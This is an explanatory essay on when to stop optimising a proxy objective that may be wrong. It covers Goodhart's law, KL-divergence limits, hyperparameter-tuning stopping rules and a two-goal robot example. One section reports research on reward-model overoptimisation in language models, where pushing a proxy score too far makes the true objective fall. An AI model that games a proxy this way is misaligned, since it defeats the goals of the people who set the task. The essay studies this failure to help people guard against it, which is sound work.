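# When to stop optimising an objective that may be wrong

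## What a stopping rule is and why doubt about the objective matters

Optimisation is the search for the option that makes some stated measure, called the objective, as large or as small as possible. Engineers use it to shape aircraft wings, transport planners use it to draw up timetables, and computer scientists use it to train machine-learning models. Searching longer might always turn up a slightly better option, so whoever runs the search needs a stopping rule, which is a condition for ending the search that can be checked while it runs.

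Textbook stopping rules take the objective as given and end the search once the score is close enough to the best possible. Often nobody can write down or measure the true objective, which is what the people who set the task want, so they optimise a proxy, a measurable objective that they hope will track the true one. If the proxy may be wrong, a higher score need not mean a better result, and the decision to stop depends on how far to trust the score as well as on the resources the search uses.

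Suppose a town is choosing among three bus networks. The council may want to cut passengers' travelling time, or it may want as many residents as possible to live near a stop, and it has not settled which. These two are the plausible objectives, the ones that the available evidence does not rule out. A consultant scores every plan from 0 to 100 on both, and the council agrees that a point on one scale is worth a point on the other. (In real planning that agreement would be hard to get.)

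| Plan | Travelling time | Access to a stop |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 74 |
| B | 76 | 80 |
| C | 40 | 38 |

Both objectives put C last by a wide margin. A leads B by 4 points on travelling time, and B leads A by 6 on access, so the two measures of the difference between A and B are 10 points apart, which is more than either lead. Regret is the difference in value between the chosen solution and the best one available. Choosing C means a regret of 40 or 42 points, depending on which objective is the true one, compared with 0 or 6 for A and 4 or 0 for B. Nearly all the value comes from rejecting C, and the council can do that without choosing between the objectives. It could also keep both A and B as options, which would be a small version of the near-optimal sets that energy planners compute.

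Suppose a computer searches for plans using travelling time as the proxy, and finds C, then B, then A. Optimisation pressure is how strongly the search optimises the proxy, and one measure of it is the number of plans examined. Moving from C to B raises both scores, but moving from B to A raises the proxy by 4 points and lowers access by 6.

### Three reasons to stop

One reason to stop at B is cost. If finding A takes another month of consultancy, and the council values that month at more than 4 points, the search should end at B even if travelling time is exactly what the town wants. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, give a precise rule for searches that build a statistical model of an expensive function and use it to pick the next point to try. For each untried point they compute the expected improvement, which is the average amount by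 which the result would beat the best so far, counting a worse result as zero. The search ends when no point's expected improvement exceeds the cost of evaluating it. They judge a search by its cost-adjusted regret, which is the regret of the best solution found plus the total cost of finding it. The rule goes back to Martin Weitzman's 1979 problem of closed boxes with uncertain prizes and a fee for opening each one, where it is optimal if the prizes are independent. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) takes a parallel idea in artificial intelligence from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald: a reasoner should stop thinking and act once no further computation is worth its time or energy.

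The search may also stop because the remaining gain is smaller than the disagreement among the plausible objectives. B offers four more points of travelling time, while the two objectives differ by ten points over whether A is an improvement at all. Numerical analysts have long reasoned this way about data. *A computational study of low precision incomplete Cholesky factorization preconditioners* (2025) recommends matching an equation solver's tolerance to the accuracy of the problem data, and notes that uncertain data may justify a much looser tolerance. In statistics, *Starting Small* (2016), drawing on work by Olivier Bousquet and Léon Bottou, bounds the expected shortfall of a trained model by the sum of two errors, one from limited data and one from incomplete optimisation. When the second error is much smaller than the first, more computation can remove very little of the total. However,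 *Algorithms that satisfy a stopping criterion, probably* (2014) points out that people who apply algorithms with a stopping tolerance usually find it very hard to justify any precise value for it.

One fair objection to stopping when the objectives disagree is that a council able to put odds on its two objectives can optimise the average of the two scores, weighted by those odds. It then has a single objective again and should keep searching until further search costs too much. At even odds A averages 77 and B averages 78, so moving from B to A loses a point on average, but searching for a plan that averages more than 78 would still make sense. The objection is partly right. Disagreement is a reason to stop optimising one candidate objective as though it were the only one, and that reason is strongest when nobody can defend a set of odds. Disagreement also suggests that the council should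 next try to find out which objective is true. Knowing that would let it pick the right plan and score 80 either way, 2 points better on average than choosing B without knowing. Asking residents what they want may well be cheaper than another round of search.

The remaining reason to stop is that further optimisation can do harm, and this holds even when search requires no resources. If access is the true objective, B is the turning point, the amount of optimisation pressure after which the true objective starts to fall while the proxy still rises. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models and used "overoptimisation" to mean pushing a proxy so far that the true objective suffers. The proxy's score keeps improving past the turning point, so detecting that point requires other evidence, either a second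 measurement closer to the true objective or a bound on how wrong the proxy can be.

If the objective is exactly right, a higher score is never a worse result, so the only reason to stop optimising is to save the resources that continuing would use.

### Uncertain and misspecified objectives

The council's objective is uncertain because it could be either of two written candidates. More generally, an objective is uncertain when its user knows only a set of candidates or a probability distribution over them. A misspecified objective is a single objective that differs from the true one in ways its user has not represented. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates misspecification with an engineer who builds a robot to reach a target quickly, avoiding grass where it can. She expects grass and dirt paths, but the robot meets lava, which nothing in the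 design had marked as an open question. The robot's terrain classifier has no category for lava and returns a meaningless label, so the score for crossing is arbitrary and the robot may drive straight in.

Decision theorists make the same distinction for beliefs about the world. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, follows Lars Peter Hansen and Massimo Marinacci in using "ambiguity" for doubt about which model in a set of probability models is correct, assuming one of them is. "Misspecification" is the further possibility that the correct model is outside the set. The two can occur together, as in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020), which analyses decision makers who work with several models and fear that none is correct.

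The spread among the candidate objectives measures the doubt they represent, but not any error they share. Suppose plans A and B both remove the only stop at the hospital, and neither objective counts hospital visits. The two objectives still agree that C is the worst plan by about 40 points, and both may be wrong. A rule that stops when the gain falls below the disagreement would not have stopped the town at C.

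Some misspecification in an objective can be turned into uncertainty about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose treating the written score as evidence about what the designer wanted, interpreted in light of the setting she had in mind. If that setting contained only grass and dirt, a score that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour as one that ignores it, so the robot's software should keep both as possibilities. A cautious planner then steers round any lava it encounters. However, the method does not protect against a hazard that none of the candidate scores could penalise.

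### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its link with the goal once people optimise it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it for control purposes. The better-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways the link can fail, and stopping earlier does not help equally with all of them.

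In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting a high score also selects for high noise. Stopping earlier does not usually help. Gao and colleagues show that if the goal and noise are independent and normally distributed, the expected goal still rises with the proxy, only more slowly. If their variances are equal, it rises by half a point for each extra point of proxy. The right response is still to choose the highest-scoring option, but to expect it to achieve less of the goal than its score suggests.

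In the extremal variant, the search reaches unusual conditions where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when the wind is too strong for a gauge to record. Stopping earlier helps most in this variant, provided the search ends before it leaves familiar cases.

In the causal variant, acting on the proxy breaks the connection to the goal that made the proxy informative. Stopping earlier helps if the damage grows with the action, as when each new windmill slows the wind for the others. It only saves effort if the action has no effect on the goal, as when a teacher just changes the grades.

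In the adversarial variant, other agents exploit the proxy for their own goals. The usual example is a story about colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which encouraged people to breed them. Weaker optimisation pressure may make such gaming less rewarding, but agents who know the measure can prepare for it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a case in which agents corrupt the pool before the official selects from it.

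*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the classification's adversarial category is too broad to be of much use and that its regressional category hardly resembles the original law. The second objection has some merit when deciding whether to stop, because ordinary regressional error is a reason to discount a score but seldom a reason to end a search. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that as optimisation grows stronger, the problems appear in roughly the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. A proxy that has worked well under weak optimisation may therefore still fail under stronger optimisation.

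The failure varies in severity. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines how the average value of the goal changes among outcomes whose proxy score exceeds a rising threshold. In the "benign" case, the proxy becomes uninformative at high scores, but the average still rises to the goal's maximum. In the "weak" case, it stays below some ceiling short of that maximum, and in the "strong" case it falls to the goal's minimum. Stopping earlier saves only effort if the goal levels off, but prevents a worse result if the goal would fall. The severity depends largely on how often the proxy makes very large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution, and a strong one when very large errors are more common than very large values of the goal. This qualifies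 the reassuring result for regressional error above, which assumed normal noise. The frequency of extreme errors is also hard to estimate in practice, because they are rare in any sample collected before the search begins.

The effect of optimising a proxy depends on the measure, the choices available and the environment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that these mechanisms do not imply that every proxy becomes harmful or that stronger optimisation always lowers the target.

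### Measuring optimisation pressure

A rule for stopping early needs a measure of how far optimisation has gone. The simplest measures are counts, such as the number of training steps or the number of candidates in best-of-n. Best-of-n draws n candidates from the reference distribution and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The reference distribution is the behaviour before optimisation, such as the outputs of an untuned language model. Another measure is the increase in the proxy score.

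Researchers who train language models often measure how far the behaviour has moved from the reference distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, take outputs from the optimised system, find for each the logarithm of how many times more probable it is now than it was before, and average:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

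Here π is the optimised distribution, π_ref is the reference distribution and y is an output. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as the optimised system concentrates on outputs that were rare under the reference distribution.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, consider a system that gives one of two answers with equal probability and a proxy that scores the second higher. Best-of-2 returns the first answer only if both draws produce it, so its probability falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and the KL divergence from the original distribution is about 0.13. However large n becomes, the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, because at most the system always gives the second answer. A common formula for the divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives about 5.9 at n = 1,000. Beirami and colleagues prove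 that this formula is only an upper bound, which is close to the true value when every output is improbable and n is not too large. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a corresponding bound for the divergence with the two distributions swapped, n − 1 − log n, which is about 992 at n = 1,000.

Pressure can also be set in advance. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) let a system maximise λ times its expected proxy score minus its KL divergence from a baseline chosen without knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. At λ near zero the system stays close to the baseline, and as λ grows it approaches a pure maximiser of the proxy. They prove that, however tight the limit on how much information a proxy may carry about the true objective, some proxy within that limit does better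 than the baseline at some positive λ, provided the baseline options sometimes differ in true value. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Under further conditions, a sufficiently capable system that maximises such a proxy without restraint does worse than the baseline. The theorem does not show how to find a useful amount of pressure, or guarantee that one exists for the proxy a designer happens to have.

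KL divergence is also an imperfect scale for deciding when to stop, because a large KL can come from changes that affect neither the proxy nor the true objective, while a small, targeted change can alter a system's behaviour substantially and add little KL. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using it to compare how much different methods have optimised. A KL limit that suits best-of-n may be far too strict or too loose for another method of optimising the same proxy.

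## Tuning a model's settings against a score measured with error

People who tune a machine-learning model can measure optimisation pressure by counting the settings they have tried. They can often also estimate from their own data how wrong the proxy is likely to be. This estimate, which is uncommon in other optimisation problems, lets them use a stopping rule that compares the remaining gain with the error in the score.

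A training algorithm learns most of a model's numbers from data, but the user must choose some settings, called hyperparameters, before training. XGBoost, a program that predicts by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees, has hyperparameters for the number of trees, their depth and the speed of learning, among others. A configuration is one complete choice of these values. The user wants the configuration with the lowest error on new cases. Nobody can measure that error in advance, so the search minimises error on validation data, which the training algorithm did not use. Validation error is the proxy, and error on new cases is the true objective.

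*Overfitting in Bayesian Optimization* (Makarova, Klein and colleagues, 2021) proposes ending the search once the largest plausible remaining improvement in validation error is smaller than the standard error of the validation error. A standard error is the typical gap between an estimate and the quantity it estimates. The paper argues that improvements smaller than this no longer reliably mean a lower error on new cases.

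### The search and the score

Training a model under one configuration can take minutes or hours, so trying thousands is rarely practical. Bayesian optimisation starts with a few configurations and fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to their validation errors. The Gaussian process predicts the validation error of any untested configuration and gives a standard deviation, which is small close to tested configurations and large far from them. An acquisition function, such as the expected improvement that Makarova and colleagues use, combines the two numbers to rate how worthwhile each configuration would be to try. The computer evaluates the most promising one, refits the Gaussian process and repeats. The best configuration found so far is called the incumbent. Most users stop after a fixed number of evaluations.

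Cross-validation gives a steadier validation error from a small dataset. In the ten-fold version, the computer divides the data into ten equal parts, called folds, trains on nine of them and measures the error on the tenth. It does this ten times, so that every fold serves once as validation data, and averages the ten errors. The spread of the ten errors gives some idea of how far to trust the average. The method requires ten training runs for every configuration.

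### From proxy regret to true regret

Makarova and colleagues justify their rule with a short bound. Let f(x) be the error of configuration x on new cases and f̂(x) its validation error, and suppose the two differ by at most e for every configuration. The search returns a configuration x_t with regret r on the proxy, meaning that its validation error is r above the lowest validation error of any configuration. Let x* be the configuration with the lowest error on new cases.

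1. f(x_t) ≤ f̂(x_t) + e, because the two scores differ by at most e.
2. f̂(x_t) ≤ f̂(x*) + r, because x_t is within r of the lowest validation error, and x* cannot have a lower one than that.
3. f̂(x*) ≤ f(x*) + e, because the two scores also differ by at most e at x*.

Chaining the three lines gives

$$f(x_t) - f(x^*) \le 2e + r.$$

The true regret can equal the bound, 2e + r. For example, if e = 0.01 and r = 0.005, the chosen configuration could have a validation error of 0.105 and a true error of 0.115, while another has a validation error of 0.100 and a true error of 0.090. The true regret is then 0.115 − 0.090 = 0.025, which equals 2e + r.

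Searching longer reduces r but not e. When r has fallen to e, the guarantee is 3e, and even a perfect search from there would lower it only to 2e, an improvement of a third. Stopping at r = e is therefore reasonable, although the algebra doesn't rule out stopping at half of e or twice e instead.

### Estimating r and e

Nobody knows the lowest possible validation error during a search, so r needs an upper bound. The Gaussian process supplies one. Draw a band around its prediction μ(x), extending √β standard deviations σ(x) above and below. If the bands are right, the incumbent's validation error is no higher than the lowest upper band among the tested configurations, and the best validation error anywhere is no lower than the lowest lower band over the whole search space. The largest plausible improvement is the difference:

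$$\hat R_t = \min_{x \text{ tested}}\left[\mu_t(x) + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_t(x)\right] - \min_{x}\left[\mu_t(x) - \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_t(x)\right]$$

The width of the bands is partly improvised. Makarova and colleagues take β from a theorem that uses the number of possible configurations, replace that number with the number of hyperparameters, and then divide β by five, as other researchers commonly do. With three hyperparameters and 100 evaluations, each band is about 2.3 standard deviations from the prediction. Without the division, the distance would be about 5.1. Narrower bands let the search end sooner, but the theorem's formal guarantee no longer applies.

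For e they use the spread across folds. If the ten fold errors were independent, the variance of their average would be a tenth of the variance between folds. They are not independent, because any two of the ten training sets have eight folds in common. A correction that Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio published in 2003 adds the ratio of validation data to training data:

$$s^2 = \left(\frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{9}\right)s_{\text{cv}}^2 \approx 0.21\, s_{\text{cv}}^2$$

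Here s_cv is the standard deviation of the ten fold errors and s is the standard error of their average. Suppose the incumbent's fold errors have a standard deviation of 0.02. Their variance is 0.0004 and the corrected variance is about 0.000084. The stopping threshold is the square root of the corrected variance, about 0.009. If the incumbent's upper band is at 0.150 and the lowest lower band anywhere is at 0.128, an improvement of 0.022 is still plausible, so the search continues. Some evaluations later, the bands might be at 0.146 and 0.139. The gap of 0.007 is below the threshold, so the search ends. Without the correction, the threshold would have been about 0.006 and the search would have continued.

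The threshold uses the incumbent's own fold variance because this variance differs between configurations. The rule cannot end a search in its first 20 evaluations, when the Gaussian process is still unreliable.

The bound uses e, the largest error at any configuration, whereas the rule uses s, the typical error at one. If the errors at 200 configurations were independent and normally distributed, the largest would usually be close to three standard errors, or nearly 0.03 in the example. The 2e + r argument therefore explains why it makes sense to compare r with e, but stopping under the rule does not guarantee that the true regret is at most 3s.

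### Time saved and accuracy lost

In their 2021 experiments, Makarova and colleagues tuned linear models, random forests (which average many decision trees) and XGBoost on 19 tabular datasets, each with fewer than 10,000 examples. They repeated every search with ten random seeds and allowed up to 200 evaluations. They compared the test error, measured on data not used for training or tuning, with and without early stopping. In more than half of the runs, the rule never ended the search early.

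A fuller 2022 version of the work compares several stopping rules for XGBoost and random forests. The figures below are averages over the two algorithms. Accuracy lost is the rise in test error caused by stopping, divided by the test error after stopping.

| Stopping rule | Time saved | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation threshold, variance factor 0.21 | 23% | 0.4% |
| Same rule, variance factor 0.5 | 40% | 1.0% |
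| No improvement for 50 evaluations | 50% | 1.8% |
| No improvement for 30 evaluations | 68% | 2.4% |
| Expected improvement below 10⁻¹⁶ | 81% | 4.9% |

A loss of 0.4% would raise a test error of 10% only to about 10.04%. But every rule in the table that saves more time also loses more accuracy. The cross-validation threshold may do well mainly because it stops late, and a simpler rule with more patience, say 100 evaluations without improvement, might do about as well. A better argument for the threshold is that it adapts to the dataset and the algorithm, so the user does not have to guess how much patience each task needs. In the 2021 experiments, its effect on test error also varied less from run to run than the effects of the other rules.

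The rule ended XGBoost searches less often than it ended the other searches. Makarova and colleagues suspected that the cause was XGBoost's nine hyperparameters, since Gaussian processes work best with few dimensions, and their bands stay wide when they predict poorly. When they tuned only three of the nine hyperparameters, the average time saving rose by half.

Makarova and colleagues also tested the rule on two collections of precomputed neural-network results, HPO-Bench and NAS-Bench-201. These provide no cross-validation variance, so the user has to supply the threshold. On the HPO-Bench dataset "parkinsons", a tolerance of 0.001 saved 4% of the running time and lost 3% of the accuracy, while a tolerance of 0.01 saved 90% and lost 38%. On "naval", even a tolerance of 0.0001 saved 79%, with a loss of 4%, and at 0.01 the loss was 50%, meaning the test error roughly doubled. The image-classification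 tasks in NAS-Bench-201 were less sensitive, with losses between 2% and 11% at a tolerance of 0.01. Makarova and colleagues report that the rule met tolerances set by hand in this way in 80% to 90% of cases. That rate comes from the neural benchmarks, so it is weak evidence about how well the cross-validation threshold works. The variation between datasets also suggests that a user with no estimate of e has to guess the tolerance instead of the budget.

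### When longer tuning made the model worse

Stopping early can lower test error as well as save time. On one dataset, Makarova and colleagues tuned a linear model 100 times and found that the average test error rose during the search while the validation error settled down. Cross-validation did not prevent this. The effect was much smaller for XGBoost and random forests on the same data. They suggest this was probably because the linear model's validation and test errors were only weakly correlated, so choosing configurations with low validation error did little to lower test error.

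Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, which made it clearer how common this is. They define overtuning as the incumbent's test error minus the lowest test error of any incumbent so far, so it is positive whenever an earlier incumbent had a lower test error. They then divide it by the largest improvement in test error the run had achieved. A value of 0.1 means a tenth of that improvement was lost, and a value of 1 means all of it was.

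About 60% of runs showed no overtuning, and about 10% had values above 1, meaning the final configuration did worse on test data than the first one tried. These percentages exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning barely improved the test result, because dividing by a near-zero improvement would make the measure meaningless. One collection showed almost no overtuning, while two others showed it in more than half of their runs. Larger datasets and repeated cross-validation reduced its frequency and size. Longer searches made it more likely, though the effect levelled off.

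Schneider and colleagues also tested Makarova's rule, on searches of up to 250 evaluations with five-fold cross-validation. Among runs with some overtuning, early stopping reduced the relative size of the overtuning by about 24%, which they regard as a small benefit. They suggest it was small because cross-validation and Bayesian optimisation had already reduced the problem, because a search that ends early may miss configurations that really are better, and because no unbiased estimator exists for the variance of a cross-validation score.

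The modest result is unsurprising because the rule compares the plausible gain with the standard error, and neither quantity shows whether the test error has started to rise. If it starts to rise while the bands are still wide, the rule will let the search continue.

### Gains below the threshold

The 2e + r bound limits how bad the result can be. When r is much smaller than e, further search cannot improve this bound by much, but it may still improve the result, because noise in a score usually reduces the expected gain from selecting on it without eliminating it. The tabular experiments are consistent with this: searches that ran to the full budget had slightly lower test errors on average than searches that the rule ended early.

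A more serious objection is that two configurations can share errors. Suppose that A's error varies across the ten folds with a standard deviation of 0.02, because some folds contain harder cases, and that B does better than A by 0.004 on every fold. The folds are just as uneven for B, so the threshold is still about 0.009, and the improvement falls well below it even though B does better on all ten folds. The difficulty of the folds affects both configurations equally, so it cancels when one configuration's error is subtracted from the other's.

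If both validation errors have standard error s and the correlation between them is ρ, the standard error of their difference is

$$s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

With s at 0.009, the standard deviation of the error in the difference between two scores is about 0.013 when their errors are uncorrelated, 0.009 when ρ is 0.5, and 0.004 when ρ is 0.9. Makarova's threshold is therefore the right test of whether one configuration beats another only when ρ is 0.5. It is too strict about small gains at higher correlations and too lenient at lower ones.

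Theory suggests that the validation errors of different configurations are often highly correlated. Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, study how these errors behave as the dataset grows. When the correlation is strong, the curve of validation errors is essentially the true curve moved up or down, so finding the lowest point is almost as easy as if the true curve were known. In their model, the correlation is strongest between configurations with similar hyperparameter values. This matters for stopping because a search refining a good configuration compares similar configurations.

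The correlation between configurations' errors also depends on how the user splits the data. With a single split that sets aside a fifth of the data for validation, the error variance is five times as large as under cross-validation. Drawing a new split for each configuration then cuts the covariance between two configurations' errors to a fifth. Nagler and colleagues find that this reshuffling can help when the true curve is nearly flat and the errors are only weakly correlated, because it reduces the risk that one unlucky split makes a whole region of good configurations look bad. When the errors are strongly correlated, reshuffling loses the cancellation between them and makes the search harder. For cross-validation, reshuffling the folds makes almost no difference in large samples, since every example serves once as validation data either way.

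So the threshold can end a search too soon. A user who keeps the fold-by-fold results could check for this by calculating the standard error of the differences between tested configurations, which shows how much of the noise cancels. The check would not settle the matter for untried configurations, and repeated use of the same folds can still favour configurations that happen to suit them. The accuracy lost on the tabular datasets was small, perhaps partly because the bands overstate the improvement that remains, especially with many hyperparameters. This delays stopping, which counteracts the threshold's tendency to end the search too early.

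### Older forms of the argument

*The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007) analysed how approximate optimisation affects a trained model. Slides by Bottou list estimation error, which comes from limited data; optimisation error, which comes from incomplete optimisation; and approximation error, which arises because the chosen family of models may not contain the best possible predictor. Estimation error corresponds to e above, and optimisation error to r.

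Bottou and Bousquet's advice depends on which resource is scarce. If the number of examples is the limit, they recommend in their slides reducing the optimisation error to zero, because there is computing time to spare. If computing time is the limit, a rough minimum on more data can beat an exact minimum on less. Their argument therefore gives a reason to stop only when computing time is limited. Makarova's datasets are small, which by this argument would favour optimising fully, but each evaluation requires ten training runs, so computing time is scarce too.

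The discrepancy principle, which the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Morozov proposed in 1966, makes a stronger claim. It applies to inverse problems, in which someone tries to recover a cause from noisy measurements of its effect, such as a sharp photograph from a blurred one. An iterative method proposes a sharp picture, blurs it by calculation, compares the result with the recorded photograph and adjusts. Let δ be the known size of the measurement noise. Morozov's principle says to stop once the mismatch between the calculated and the recorded data has fallen to about δ:

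$$\|A x_k - y\| \le \tau\delta, \qquad \tau \ge 1$$

Here x_k is the picture after k steps, A is the blurring operation, y is the recorded photograph and τ is a safety factor, usually a little above 1. The true picture, once blurred, would still differ from the recorded photograph by about δ, so a picture that fits more closely must be fitting noise.

In problems such as image deblurring, the recovered picture gets worse after a certain number of steps even though the fit keeps improving, because blurring almost erases fine detail and undoing it magnifies any noise at that scale. Hyperparameter tuning has no equally general mechanism that makes the result worse as the score improves. A lower validation error may reflect real progress, luck or both, and most runs in Schneider and colleagues' data showed no overtuning. Morozov's and Makarova's stopping rules both need an estimate of the noise,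 but Morozov's also protects against a known source of harm, whereas Makarova's mainly identifies where the evidence for further gains becomes weak.

### Stopping rules from 2024 to 2026

Most later work on stopping Bayesian optimisation has tried to measure r more accurately. In *Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds*, Wilson (2024) lets the user choose a tolerance ε and an acceptable probability of failure δ. The search stops once some configuration is within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ, according to the statistical model. To estimate that probability, the method draws many functions from the Gaussian process and counts how often the candidate's value is within ε of the function's optimum. It keeps drawing until a confidence interval for the probability lies entirely above or below 1 − δ.

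When the Gaussian process matched the function exactly, Wilson's rule met its 95% target on every problem. In one four-dimensional test with noisy evaluations, it stopped after a median of 86 evaluations, while a rule based on the gap between confidence bands ran to the limit of 256. The results were less reliable when the computer had to estimate the model's settings. On a standard six-dimensional test function, a third of the searches overestimated the function's smoothness and settled in the wrong local minimum. Wilson acknowledges that a bad model can end a search much too soon or far too late, and recommends cautious assumptions and a large fixed budget as an upper limit.

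Wang, Wang and Wei (2026) seek a firmer guarantee in *Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization*. For searches that always evaluate the point with the most optimistic band, they tighten an existing regret bound by more than 30% in the settings they report, and stop when the bound drops below ε. This guarantee can require many more evaluations. On six-dimensional functions drawn from a known model, their rule used between 483 and 510 of the 512 evaluations allowed, whereas Wilson's stopped after about 15 and still succeeded in 92 to 96% of runs. The extra caution helped more on practical tasks. When tuning a random forest to recognise handwritten digits, their rule stopped after 57 of 128 evaluations and succeeded in 78% of runs, against 62% for Wilson's rule. Neither reached the 95% target, though even using all 128 evaluations succeeded in only 94% of runs.

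Neither rule accounts for error in the objective. Wilson's and Wang's statistical models both include noise, but as a fresh random error at each evaluation. Two evaluations of the same configuration on the same ten folds differ only through randomness in training, and any error from having this dataset rather than another is the same both times. Wang and colleagues score their practical tasks on validation error itself, so a configuration that suits the validation data by chance counts as a success. They advise setting ε to the smallest difference that matters for the decision. A user could instead set it to the cross-validation standard error, which would combine Makarova's threshold with either of the newer ways of bounding r.

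The cost-based rule of Xie and colleagues also takes the score at face value, and it tended to do worse where validation error was a poorer guide to test error. Their searches minimised validation error on 35 datasets, but they judged the results by test error. For each dataset, they compared the 20 best configurations by validation error with the 20 best by test error. The two lists overlapped by 84% on average on the 21 datasets where their rule ranked among the top three, but by only 36% on the 14 where it ranked lower. They caution that this association does not prove the mismatch caused the weaker results. They also tested a version of Makarova's rule with a fixed threshold of 0.01 instead of the cross-validation one. When paired with the search methods they favour, this version ran to the cap of 200 evaluations in 585 of 600 trials, while their own rule did so in 16.

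Of these rules, only Makarova's cross-validation threshold includes an estimate of how wrong the objective might be. In 1997, Andrew Ng proposed a method for finding how many models one can consider before selection starts to overfit the validation data. It estimates the true error of the best of n models for different values of n. Schneider and colleagues note that this method works well when validation scores are noisy but is too cautious when they are not. It also assumes that each configuration is drawn independently at random, so it doesn't apply to Bayesian optimisation, where each choice depends on earlier results.

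## A robot unsure which of two goals is right

Makarova's rule compares the remaining gain with the error in a single score. When the doubt is about which of several scores is right, even a very large disagreement between them isn't necessarily a reason to stop. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, showed this in *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) with a robot that can move left or right along a row of squares.

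A robot starts in the centre of a row of three squares. On each turn it moves one square or stays where it is. One candidate objective gives a point for every turn that ends in the left square, and the other gives a point for every turn that ends in the right square. The robot's software assigns a probability of 50.1% to the left objective and 49.9% to the right one, and the robot never receives further evidence. Over 100 turns, the plans compare as follows.

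| Plan | Turns on the left | Turns on the right | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left and stay | 100 | 0 | 50.1 |
| Go right and stay | 0 | 100 | 49.9 |
| Spend half the time on the left, then cross | 50 | 49 | 49.5 |
| Keep moving back and forth | 25 | 25 | 25.0 |

The robot's best strategy is to go left and stay there, although this ignores an objective that is almost as likely to be the true one. A turn on the left is worth 0.501 points on average and a turn on the right 0.499, however many turns the robot has already spent in either place. Switching therefore never becomes worthwhile, and crossing wastes a turn.

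Armstrong argues that committing to the more probable objective is the best policy under both objectives, even though it looks unfair to the less probable one. Suppose someone cares only about how many turns the robot spends on the right, and doesn't yet know which objective it will consider more probable. If each is equally likely to be the more probable one, a robot that commits will spend an average of 50 turns on the right. A robot that splits its time will spend 49 or 50 there, depending on which side it visits first, and one that keeps moving back and forth will spend 25. Someone who cares only about the left would reason in the same way, and either of them would object to the policy only after learning which objective the robot considers more probable.

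### The argument against stopping

The robot is a special case of the argument that the town council could average its two objectives and keep optimising. Its premises are:

1. The optimiser has a probability for each candidate objective. These probabilities are correct given the evidence, and the true objective is among the candidates.
2. The candidates share a scale, so a point on one is worth a point on any other.
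3. The probability-weighted average of an option's scores is its value, and this average is itself an objective.
4. Only cost is a reason to stop optimising an objective that is exactly right.

Doubt about the objective is therefore not in itself a reason to stop. *AISC team report* (2023), written by participants in the AI Safety Camp research programme, also concludes that with well-calibrated beliefs about the true objective, maximising its expected value is always optimal. The result may still be bad, as it is for the robot almost half the time, but no other plan had a higher expected value. Someone who refuses to assign probabilities to the two goals could instead choose the plan with the best worst case, which would favour splitting the time between them.

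The reasoning is valid, so anyone arguing for stopping early has to reject one of the premises. Armstrong lists several conditions under which committing to one goal goes wrong, and these show which premises could easily be false.

### Where the premises fail

Some optimisers use only the most likely objective. In the row of three squares this makes no difference, because the most likely objective and the average both favour going left. Armstrong then adds two compromise squares. One earns 0.7 points a turn under the left objective and 0.5 under the right one, and the other earns the reverse. A robot that considers only the left objective still goes to the left square, which earns an average of 0.501 points a turn. The better compromise square earns an average of 0.501 × 0.7 + 0.499 × 0.5, or about 0.600. The robot would do better if it took both objectives into account and kept optimising.

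Averaging does not always lead to a compromise. In another of Armstrong's versions, a square earns 1.5 points a turn under the left objective and loses 0.1 under the right one. Its average is about 0.70, so the robot should go there, although under the right objective it would do better to stay in the centre. A small error in the probabilities matters little when good compromises exist, but without them, a shift in one objective's probability from 50.1% to 49.9% can send the robot to the opposite end of the row.

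A more serious problem arises when the robot gives the true objective too little probability. Armstrong considers this typical of the cases people worry about, because the proxies people write down tend to be too simple, and a learning process that penalises complexity will favour them. At the extreme, the robot doesn't consider the true objective at all. Suppose it really earns its points in the centre square. Going left and staying there earns nothing, moving back and forth earns 50, and never moving earns 100. Less optimisation would have been better, but the robot could not discover this from its own calculation.

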